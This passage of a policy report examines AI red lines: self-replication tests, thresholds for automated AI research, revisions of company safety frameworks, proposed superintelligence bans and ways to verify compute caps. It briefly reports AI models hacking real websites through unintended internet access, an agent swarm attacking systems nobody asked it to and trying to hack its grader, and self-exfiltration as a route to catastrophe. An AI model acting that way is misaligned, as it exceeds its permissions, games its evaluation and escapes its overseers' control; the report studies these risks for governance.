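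Whether the models crossed the red line also depends on its wording. The campaign's version concerns replication without human authorisation, but Pan and colleagues told their models to replicate, so the test did not show unauthorised replication. If the line limits behaviour, the models did not cross it, but if it limits building systems that are capable of replicating, they could be said to have crossed it, provided that copying files on one computer counts as replication. An international agreement would have to settle these questions in its text. Otherwise, governments could run the same test and disagree about whether a company had broken the rule.

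In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the UK institute reported that success rates on its self-replication tests, which were run in controlled settings, had risen from about 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

Meanwhile, companies gave self-replication less weight in their frameworks. Anthropic had originally treated it as a trigger for stronger safeguards. In October 2024, two months before the Fudan paper, Anthropic turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" that only prompts more testing and preparation, because it no longer thought that the ability, at the level it had first considered, required ASL-3 safeguards. In April 2025, OpenAI put self-replication among several new "research" categories, as Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported.

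Anthropic still considers the danger that a model could copy itself out of the company's systems and operate on its own, which its August 2026 risk report lists among eight routes to catastrophe. Anthropic argues that it would probably notice and stop such an attempt. Mowshowitz, who reviewed the report, is not convinced. He points out that models in one Anthropic evaluation had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, and that the company found out only through a later review. This doesn't show that a model can establish itself outside a company's control, but it does show that whether it can depends on the company's security and monitoring, which a test of the model alone cannot measure.

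### Automated AI research

Automated research is harder to test than hacking because it involves the work of a whole organisation over many months. Its definition matters beyond company policy because some researchers want to make it a red line. Experts can also disagree about what the same evidence means. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 workshop, some observers see AI's growing role in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

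Anthropic considers its threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" in progress that probably comes from automation. The second condition requires progress at twice the normal pace. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two normal years would bring a gain of 9 × 9 = 81, so meeting the condition takes an 81-fold gain in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the pace of progress, because research also needs computing power and time for experiments.

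In July 2026, Anthropic decided that, to meet the threshold, AI must also make progress faster than it used to be, not just faster than it would be without AI. Suppose that progress would have slowed from ninefold to threefold a year as good ideas became harder to find, but research done by AI kept it at ninefold. AI would have doubled the pace, since two years of threefold gains make one ninefold gain, but the threshold would not be met because progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might continue at the same pace, while the threshold is meant to catch the start of a process that keeps speeding up. It admits that this has been difficult to define.

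Tests of the models themselves have given mixed results. Mythos 5 made poor choices in the open-ended research task and occasionally misread nuanced instructions in METR's difficult software tasks. METR (2026) concluded that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was substantially better than Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at tasks whose results are easy to verify, based mainly on its strong performance on one task and on information from Anthropic. METR thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, but was uncertain.

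Anthropic gives each new model the same optimisation task at release. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview a 52-fold speed-up by April 2026, according to Winsome Marketing's summary of a report by the company. A skilled human achieves about a fourfold speed-up in four to eight hours. In the August risk report, a model that Anthropic uses only internally scored 62.8% on a test of whether it could stand in for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

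These results are compatible, because in an optimisation task a model can try something, measure whether the program runs faster, and try again, while open-ended research requires deciding which ideas deserve an expensive experiment. METR had seen Mythos 5 make poor choices of a similar kind. Its tests therefore suggest that Mythos 5 could not yet replace a research team. They are weaker evidence about the pace of progress, because a company might speed up a great deal by having AI do the programming while people choose the ideas.

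Anthropic first measured the pace partly by surveying its staff. METR (2026) reviewed the automated-research section of the company's February 2026 risk report and found that the section's conclusion was not adequately supported. The survey was small, its questions were coarse, and people are known to be bad at answering such questions accurately. METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the chance of a large acceleration well before full automation.

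In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of its report. It put its central estimate just below two and considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but still wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR read the private version and calculated from its figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that they had not.

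In Anthropic's example, progress is normally ninefold per year. Speeding it up by a factor of 1.97 would produce a 76-fold gain in a year, while a factor of 2 would produce an 81-fold gain. No existing measurement is precise enough to distinguish the two.

METR's own estimate of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models is highly uncertain. A small team worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current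 acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, but adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

The threshold requires a judgement about causes as well as speed, and outsiders cannot check that judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the evidence might help other developers speed up. This is a real concern when the danger is faster AI development, but it means the public can see METR's conclusions and little of the evidence behind them.

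On 9 November, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 and wrote that the model did not appear to meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, Anthropic told investors in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models (filing quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

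The policy allows a threshold to be met by forecast, since it covers a doubling that Anthropic will "observe or expect". Waiting for proof could be dangerous, because benchmark scores reveal an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. In an earlier version of the same filing, Anthropic admitted that it had recognised a significant acceleration in the past only afterwards. But a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a test result, and Anthropic does not specify in the filing which future models it has in mind or how fast it expects them to arrive.

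Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. It plans to start ambitious security projects, log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or models, test its models' alignment systematically, and report on all of this. Anthropic must also get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a model above the threshold. Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 is not above it, so it is unclear whether the November decision triggers that duty yet.

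### Companies can rewrite their own thresholds

Anthropic revised its automated-research threshold in April and July 2026. The July change made the threshold harder to cross in at least one situation, where AI only makes up for a slowdown. Anthropic still announced in November that the threshold had been met, but critics of such revisions have stronger examples.

The most important promise was to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under Anthropic's first policy, the company would stop developing and deploying more capable models if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. In February 2026, Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and stopped committing to follow those recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers pause and careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the world may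 become less safe. It still promises to delay if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if they all have strong protections and it has not yet matched them. Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on the earlier promises when making important decisions.

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop. It argued that a biological attack was more likely to come through a jailbreak that many users could share than through theft by one of a few employees. The argument is plausible, but the change looks worse because Anthropic made it just before the requirement was due to apply.

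OpenAI also loosened its framework in April 2025, allowing itself to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind's latest changes mostly made its framework stricter. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas, alongside its existing critical levels, according to an update to an earlier announcement (Google DeepMind, 2025). *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary, welcomes the new levels and a stricter security standard, but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with little accountability to outsiders.

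Companies reply that they wrote the first thresholds with little evidence and had to correct them. The self-replication threshold supports this, since small open models can now copy themselves on a computer and no visible catastrophe has followed. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of these policies in 2023, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that one original goal was to push companies to work urgently on protections. ASL-3 had that effect, and a threshold can have it even if the company later revises it.

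Mowshowitz accepts that companies must sometimes be able to loosen their rules, because otherwise they would never write strict ones. He wants a much stricter standard for changes made when a model is about to cross a threshold. He expects that a company whose model crossed one without causing harm would change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. California's SB 53 does little to prevent this, since it lets companies choose their own thresholds. Anthropic writes that its recommendations would work best if third parties decided which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which of those arguments are good enough.

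## What have people proposed that AI, or its developers, must never do?

The mildest proposals forbid things that almost nobody openly supports, such as letting an AI system decide to launch nuclear weapons. The strictest would stop anyone from training a new model using more than 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European Union's threshold. During 2026 the debate shifted towards recursive self-improvement, because AI companies were already using their models to help build better ones. Proposals for limiting it range from a two-week wait to a complete stop.

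### Bans on uses and behaviours

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, proposed five red lines in a joint statement at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing. No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. None should unduly increase its own power, greatly help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself. The fifth is that no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other four.

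A regulator would struggle to apply some of this wording. An AI agent that rents extra computers to finish a job on time slightly increases its own power, and the statement does not define when such an increase becomes undue.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* endorses no particular list, but its organisers offer ten examples. Six are limits on use. They would keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions and forbid:

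- weapons that kill people without meaningful human control;
- social scoring and mass surveillance;
- AI systems that pretend to be human;
- AI-generated sexual abuse material and hidden manipulation of children;
- superhuman persuasion used to manipulate whole populations.

The other four are limits on behaviour. They cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, self-replication, and systems that nobody can switch off immediately if people lose control of them.

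How much these examples would forbid depends on how a single word in each is interpreted. The cyberattack example prohibits the "uncontrolled release" of agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure. OpenAI could argue that its release of GPT-6 Astra was controlled, because it planned to give testers the most advanced hacking functions first. The weapons example prohibits deploying systems that "facilitate" the development of weapons of mass destruction, but doesn't define how much help is too much. In Anthropic's 2025 trial, people wrote much better plans for acquiring a biological weapon with Claude Opus 4 than with the internet alone. A strict reader could conclude that Anthropic should never have sold the model, but a lenient one could reply that the company's filters keep that help from users.

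The European Union has already written some limits on AI use into law. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned social scoring, AI that manipulates people into serious harm, the mass scraping of face images to build recognition databases, and most emotion recognition at work and in schools. It also forbids the police to use live face recognition in public places, except for purposes such as finding a kidnapped child or preventing a terrorist attack. Fines can reach 7% of worldwide turnover, compared with 3% for breaking the rules on systemic-risk models. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has also banned "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, and AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

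These laws show that governments can write red lines precisely enough to enforce them, at least when the forbidden act has a recognisable victim or a visible product. They also show that lawmakers add exceptions when they see some value in a forbidden use. None of the Article 5 bans limits how capable a model may become.

### Bans on building superintelligence

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that outperforms all people at almost every mental task. The ban would stay in place until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and other people signed the statement. A draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes it in support of a moratorium on new AI data centres.

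The statement probably attracted so many signatures partly because it leaves the hard decisions open. It does not specify a measure or a body for judging whether scientists agree, or which step towards superintelligence is the first to be forbidden. Heron's developer could sign it and continue its work, since Heron is not superintelligent and nobody knows whether its successor will be. A 2023 open letter, which the same draft bill quotes, was more definite, calling on all laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

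A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tries to supply the missing rules. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because no test can show in advance which training run would produce such a system, the treaty would limit training compute instead:

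| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| New model, 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring, using only approved techniques |
| New model, above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |

Heron's 3 × 10^25 FLOP is thirty times the limit for a new model. Heron Mini would also be illegal to train, because its own training took 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. If Heron already existed when the treaty took effect, people could still use it, but its developer could train it further with at most 10^23 FLOP, a three-hundredth of the original amount.

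The limit is low enough that DeepSeek-R1, trained with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, would exceed it. Scher and colleagues propose such a low limit because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, and they think setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low. They also expect algorithms to improve before any treaty takes effect, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would then be more capable than one trained with the same amount in 2025.

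Better algorithms would also undermine the cap over time. If the compute needed for an ability falls threefold a year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would fit under the cap in 4.2 years, or in two years at Ho's tenfold rate. The treaty would therefore prohibit research that improves general-purpose AI, with exceptions for specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but argue that it is unavoidable here, because algorithms would otherwise keep improving until home computers became dangerous and governments had to monitor those too.

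The United States and China would lead the coalition, and each could veto its decisions. According to the paper, an American pause without China would gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. The halt might last for decades, until researchers had a track record of making AI systems that reliably pursue the goals people intend. Scher and colleagues accept that the halt would mean giving up valuable technology and the American lead, and that governments could misuse the power to monitor chips and researchers. They answer that a private company that controlled an obedient superintelligence would threaten freedom more.

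Much of the case depends on how likely disaster is. Scher and colleagues start from expert estimates of a roughly 10% chance of human extinction, and argue that no other industry is allowed to impose such a risk on the public. These estimates are opinions, and experts disagree widely. There is good reason to give up decades of progress if one accepts them, but not if one thinks the danger is a hundred times smaller or that supervised development could remove most of it.

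The plan also depends on acting early. According to the paper, limits on training are enough only if governments impose them before someone builds AI that can substantially automate AI development. After that, governments would also have to control how people run existing models. METR estimates that AI caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, which suggests that the deadline is close or has already passed.

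### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but it has not become law. The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had written safety rules, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

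The Act would ban a wider range of systems than the draft treaty because it sets a much lower bar for superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, says the term includes any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Many people would say the best models of 2026 fit that description.

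The Act also prohibits developing, possessing, funding or deploying any system with a "precursor" trait, meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The six listed traits include the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and the ability to get around restrictions to hack into computers. *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, points out that the sponsors' own press release attributed both abilities to existing models. By that account, the Act would outlaw the leading companies' current products. The article adds that the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations, and that the bill never defines recursive self-improvement.

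Supporters could reply that this is the purpose of the bill, since a law that applied only to future models would come too late if existing ones already have dangerous abilities. That is a reasonable defence of the pause, but it is a poor justification for imprisoning people for possessing a model that was legal the day before. Under the sponsors' summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that the sponsors expect developers to modify existing systems. However, courts would apply the text of the law, not the summary.

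The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, wants an AI agency and thinks a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, may be necessary. But he opposes the Sanders-Casar bill to ban artificial superintelligence because the ban would be permanent and the United States would impose it alone (*The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus, 2026). In November, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" that would deal only with recursive self-improvement and might win some Republican votes.

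### Limits on recursive self-improvement

In 2025, the organisers of the Global Call listed self-improvement and self-replication together as one example, but a year later self-improvement was their first demand. On 24 September 2026, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), The Future Society and AI Safety Connect asked governments to limit recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely". AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) observes that companies currently set, measure and judge their own limits. It proposes that governments use those limits as the basis for a common, independently verified threshold. An authority with enforcement powers would require developers to show that their most capable systems, including those they use only internally, are safe.

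The statement gives no number or test for that threshold. Anthropic's definition, a doubling in the pace of AI progress, is an obvious candidate, but its staff and METR could not agree on whether the company had reached it. A government that adopted that definition would face the same dispute, with legal consequences.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, made a similar demand four days later. Brakel (2026) wrote in *We must pressure AI companies* that companies should limit self-improvement at once, until researchers have done the work to make it safe. He cited the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, who had called for the same thing. In November, the institute's co-founders joined Nobel laureates, Fields medallists and the psychologist Steven Pinker in a statement condemning Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute's announcement of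 the statement, *Leading figures condemn Anthropic* (2026), quotes the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, who wants Anthropic to stop pursuing self-improvement immediately and support a law that makes its competitors stop too.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agrees about much of the danger. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He wrote that this process "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Little damage resulted, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could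 take over much of the internet.

He saw little point in the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. He thinks researchers can learn much more from current models, and that an extra year or two of safety research would greatly reduce the risk. By "pacing" he means giving that research time to keep up, without halting training.

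Amodei's second essay proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which nobody may use a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait. The rule is meant to draw a line between routine uses of AI and what he calls "full RSI", in which a model builds its successor, which builds the next, with no human involvement or understanding. He thinks any company would be wrong to do that, but he sees no reason to forbid routine uses such as writing code to filter data, which companies have relied on for years.

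If a developer finishes a much better model every 120 days, a 90-day wait would make its researchers rely on the previous model for three-quarters of that time. If AI then sped up the work so that a new model was ready every 30 days, the same wait would keep them three models behind. A fixed wait is therefore more effective than its length suggests, because it holds self-improvement back more as self-improvement speeds up.

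The rule also replaces the vague question of whether a company is engaged in recursive self-improvement with a more precise one about which model its researchers used before a certain date. Two parts are still vague. A developer could release many small upgrades and argue that none was "significantly" more capable than the last. It could also describe its work as safety research, since a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably often makes it more useful too. The rule doesn't prohibit full recursive self-improvement either. After the wait, a model could in principle build its successor without human help, unless another rule prevented it.

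Anthropic has adopted a much shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". It has also postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. Amodei recommends that everyone wait 60 to 90 days, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes Anthropic's shorter wait to competition and investor pressure. Amodei said the company might extend the wait, and that the postponement had helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security problems.

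In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), the forecaster Eli Lifland uses a model to estimate that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. If Anthropic kept its 14-day wait throughout, the delays would be about two and four weeks, respectively. Postponing one pre-training run by six weeks while other research continues would gain only two or three days. These are medians from very wide distributions, and the estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that the rule covers every small improvement.

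The mathematician Olle Häggström calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off. Six such waits would total 84 days, which is very little if researchers need years to learn how to control a superintelligent system.

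Lifland thinks even the 14-day delay would be worthwhile and useful practice, but he would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible, then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown with China, and resume slowly only if the talks failed. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". It argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that developers can build it safely.

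Amodei and Lifland disagree mostly about how long the safety work will take. If it takes an extra year or two, the United States could delay that long without China overtaking it, and Amodei's plan might succeed without China's agreement. If it takes many years, as Lifland expects, no American lead is long enough and a deal with China becomes essential. Nobody can reliably estimate the time needed, and a company that needs to keep selling new models has a reason to prefer the shorter estimate.

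### Who should set the pace?

Critics have long accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or shaping an industry's rules to suit itself. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, accused it of using fear to bring about regulation that would hurt start-ups. He was talking about state laws, a year before Amodei proposed a speed limit, but the suspicion applies to any rule a leading company recommends. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) argues that governments should take Anthropic's warning seriously without letting it entrench American laboratories or escalate the rivalry with China.

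Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, grants that Amodei means what he writes, but argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that an industry cannot be trusted to design its own supervision. Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown, and it was not worried enough to delay the sale. Karpf thinks all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, and that the company will revise them if they hinder it.

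Karpf is especially doubtful about the embedded evaluators who would check that companies keep to the agreed pace. Amodei compares them with the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors are there because the government requires it. Karpf expects that evaluators who earn much less than the engineers beside them will eventually apply for jobs at the company. He compares them with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal.

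Anthropic's record partly supports this objection. It dropped its promise to pause unilaterally and revised its automated-research threshold twice in 2026, and nobody outside the company can make it keep to 14 days. But Amodei's second essay asks for things that do not obviously benefit his company. He wants governments to be able to block both the release of a model and its use inside the company, and to require embedded evaluators by law. He also opposes any law that would weaken liability for harm or stop states from going further in most areas, in passages that *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes with approval. A waiting period would also first constrain whichever company had the best model, which in late 2026 was often Anthropic.

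Amodei argues that Anthropic must stay at the frontier to pull other companies towards better safety practices, which he calls a "race to the top". Mowshowitz objects that this also pulls them into a faster race towards superintelligence, and that even Anthropic's practices are far from good enough.

Karpf's argument is strongest against voluntary promises. If the speed limit became law, with an agency to enforce it and publicly funded evaluators, it would matter much less who first suggested it. Lawmakers would still need their own experts to decide how long the wait should be, because the only people who now know how much it would slow research are employed by the companies the law would restrain.

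### Nuclear launch, self-replication and self-improvement

A workable red line needs clear wording, broad agreement, a way to detect breaches, and a harm serious enough to justify a complete ban. No leading candidate meets all four requirements.

| | Clarity | Severity | Agreement | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI must not decide to launch nuclear weapons | Fairly high | Extreme | The American and Chinese presidents agreed on the principle in 2024 | Very hard, because launch procedures are secret |
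| AI must not copy itself without permission | Medium | Depends on the model and on whether people can stop it | Chinese and Western scientists, but no treaty | Ability is testable; secret copies are hard to find |
| AI must not build better AI without human control | Low | Possibly extreme, but uncertain | Campaigners and the UN's human rights chief; one leading company supports a speed limit | Requires access to companies' internal research |

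A state clearly crosses the nuclear red line if it hands launch authority to an AI system. It is harder to judge a case in which an officer has four minutes to approve an AI system's recommendation, and so is formally in control but has no time to question it. Other countries could not tell whether the officer was making a real decision, since no nuclear power would open its command system to inspectors. Governments could agree to this red line partly because they want to keep control of their own weapons anyway.

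The red line on self-replication scores in the middle on most criteria. Its wording would have to specify whether the copying in the Fudan experiment counts as a breach. Breaches would also vary in severity. A small open model that copies itself on a laptop harms nobody, but a highly capable one that spread through stolen cloud accounts might be impossible to remove.

The red line on self-improvement may matter most and is the hardest to apply. If AI research accelerates until people can no longer follow it, every other safeguard becomes less reliable, including tests for dangerous abilities and limits on self-replication. But the acceleration could slow when companies run short of chips or good ideas. Any precise version of the red line, whether based on a compute cap, a doubling of pace or a waiting period, forbids some harmless research and allows some that may be dangerous.

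### Why the easiest red lines restrict developers least

The organisers of the Global Call describe red lines as the "lowest common denominator" on which states can agree, which they see as a reason for optimism. It is also a weakness, because governments most easily agree to ban things that neither they nor their important companies would have to give up. In 2021, all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, adopted a recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance, but it is not binding.

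A treaty on nuclear launch would not affect training at OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, because it would bind armed forces. A ban on unauthorised self-replication would add some tests and security, but no company wants its models to escape. A strict limit on self-improvement would disrupt these companies' daily work. Anthropic's stock market filing discloses that Claude writes over 90% of its own code, according to the Future of Life Institute, and investors are paying for the resulting speed.

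The pattern has exceptions. Nudification bans were relatively easy to agree on, and they forced some products off the market. Limits on use can also cost a frontier developer money. Anthropic's $200 million contract with the American Department of War ruled out fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and in early 2026 the company refused to drop those limits, according to the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. In that case, though, the government, not the developer, wanted the limits removed.

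A red line that is easy to agree on can still prevent terrible harm, as a promise to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons could, even if it places no limits on AI companies. It might also make harder red lines easier to agree on later. Scher and colleagues would start with transparency and confidence-building measures and work up to their compute caps in stages, as arms control often has. But governments might agree on the easy lines, announce that they have dealt with the problem, and let the companies decide how fast to develop AI.

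## How could countries check that a threshold is being kept?

Countries could check a cap on training compute more easily than any other limit proposed for advanced AI, because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use a lot of electricity. But they can't yet check one reliably. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that rules about what data centres compute are unverifiable today but could become verifiable after five years of serious effort. Capability thresholds are harder to check, because an inspector needs access to the model and its developer, and developers currently decide how much to give.

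Verification, meaning checks by someone other than the developer or state concerned, matters most between rivals. The United States is unlikely to stop its companies at 10^25 FLOP if it suspects that a Chinese company is secretly continuing, and China has the same worry about American companies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task in two. Inspectors must confirm that the owner of a data centre used its chips as declared, and make sure that nobody is using other chips in secret. Satellite photographs can help find a secret data centre, but they can't show which program its chips are running.

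### Why compute is easier to check than data or algorithms

Chips are easier to control than data or algorithms because they are physical objects, as Harack and colleagues point out. An employee can secretly copy data or an algorithm onto a memory stick. Very few companies can make advanced chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures Nvidia's, and TSMC relies on machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can build. A government that knows how many chips have left the factories can work out the maximum amount of training that all their owners could do together.

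Baker and colleagues think several methods of checking could each eventually work alone. They recommend combining them, so that a cheater would have to defeat all of them at once.

| Method | What it can detect | How ready it is | What inspectors learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and sales records | Missing or undeclared chips | Needs laws and chip makers' cooperation, but no new technology | Who owns how much compute |
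| Satellite images and power data | Large undeclared data centres | Available now | Location and size of sites |
| Site inspections | Equipment that differs from the declaration | Long used in arms control | Layout and hardware |
| Cloud-provider reports | Large rented training runs | Providers already keep billing records | Customers' names and chip hours |
| Attestation, in which a chip vouches for the program it runs | Programs that differ from the declaration | Basic features exist, but a state could probably defeat them | Little, if it works as intended |
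| Network taps and power sensors | Activity missing from the declaration | Experimental | Possibly a lot, unless a trusted device analyses the data on site |
| Re-running samples of a training run | False accounts of how a model was trained | Experimental | Data, code and weights, unless this happens in a sealed facility |
| Staff interviews | Inconsistent accounts of the work | Could start soon | Whatever staff disclose |
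| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that a member of staff knows about | Could start soon | Only the violation, if the rules are narrow |

### How large a secret cluster would have to be

An H100 running at 40% of its 16-bit peak performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, or 1.25 × 10^22 in a year. A thousand of them would take about 292 days to reach 10^25 FLOP.

| Number of H100s | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
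|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
| 100 | 292 days | 8 years | 80 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 292 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 292 days |

Nobody would spend eight years on a secret training run, because better chips and algorithms would make the result obsolete long before it was finished. A cheater willing to wait one year would need about 8,000 H100s to break a cap of 10^26 FLOP, 800 to break a cap of 10^25, and 80 to break a cap of 10^24. Each tenfold cut in the cap therefore means that inspectors have to find sites a tenth of the size.

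An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, or very roughly 1.4 kilowatts including the rest of the server and the cooling. At that rate, 8,000 chips use about 11 megawatts, which is hard to hide from a grid operator. Eighty chips use about 110 kilowatts, less than many supermarkets, and fit into a few racks in an ordinary office building.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which caps new models at 10^24 FLOP, would therefore require governments to monitor any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, whatever chips it uses. This leaves a useful margin below 80 H100s. It does little to enforce the treaty's rule that developers need approval above 10^22 FLOP, because 16 H100s can pass that level in 18 days.

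Lowering the cap to keep up with better algorithms would make the inspectors' job harder. If the cap fell from 10^25 to 10^23 FLOP in two years, as Ho's tenfold yearly rate implies, the sites they had to find would shrink from 800 chips to eight, which is a single server. A low cap is safer in principle, but its value depends on whether inspectors can find small clusters. A cap of 10^25 or 10^26 is much easier to check, and the methods that Baker and colleagues describe are meant for activity on roughly that scale, with thousands of chips running for several months.

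### Finding the chips

In a chip registry, the manufacturer would record the serial number and buyer of every advanced chip, and owners would report each resale, move or breakdown. Inspectors could then visit a random sample of sites and compare the serial numbers with the register. They would need an explanation if a thousand chips were missing, though a single missing chip would not prove that anyone had broken the cap.

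A new registry could miss many chips that are already in use. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) noted that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the security features his monitoring scheme requires, and that governments might not be able to locate them. He expected these chips to matter less as newer ones became faster. Until then, they limit how small a training run inspectors can expect to detect.

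Smuggling adds to the problem, because smugglers have a strong reason to keep chips out of any register. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips, PBS News reported. Every 1,000 hidden H100s could train a 10^25 FLOP model in under ten months.

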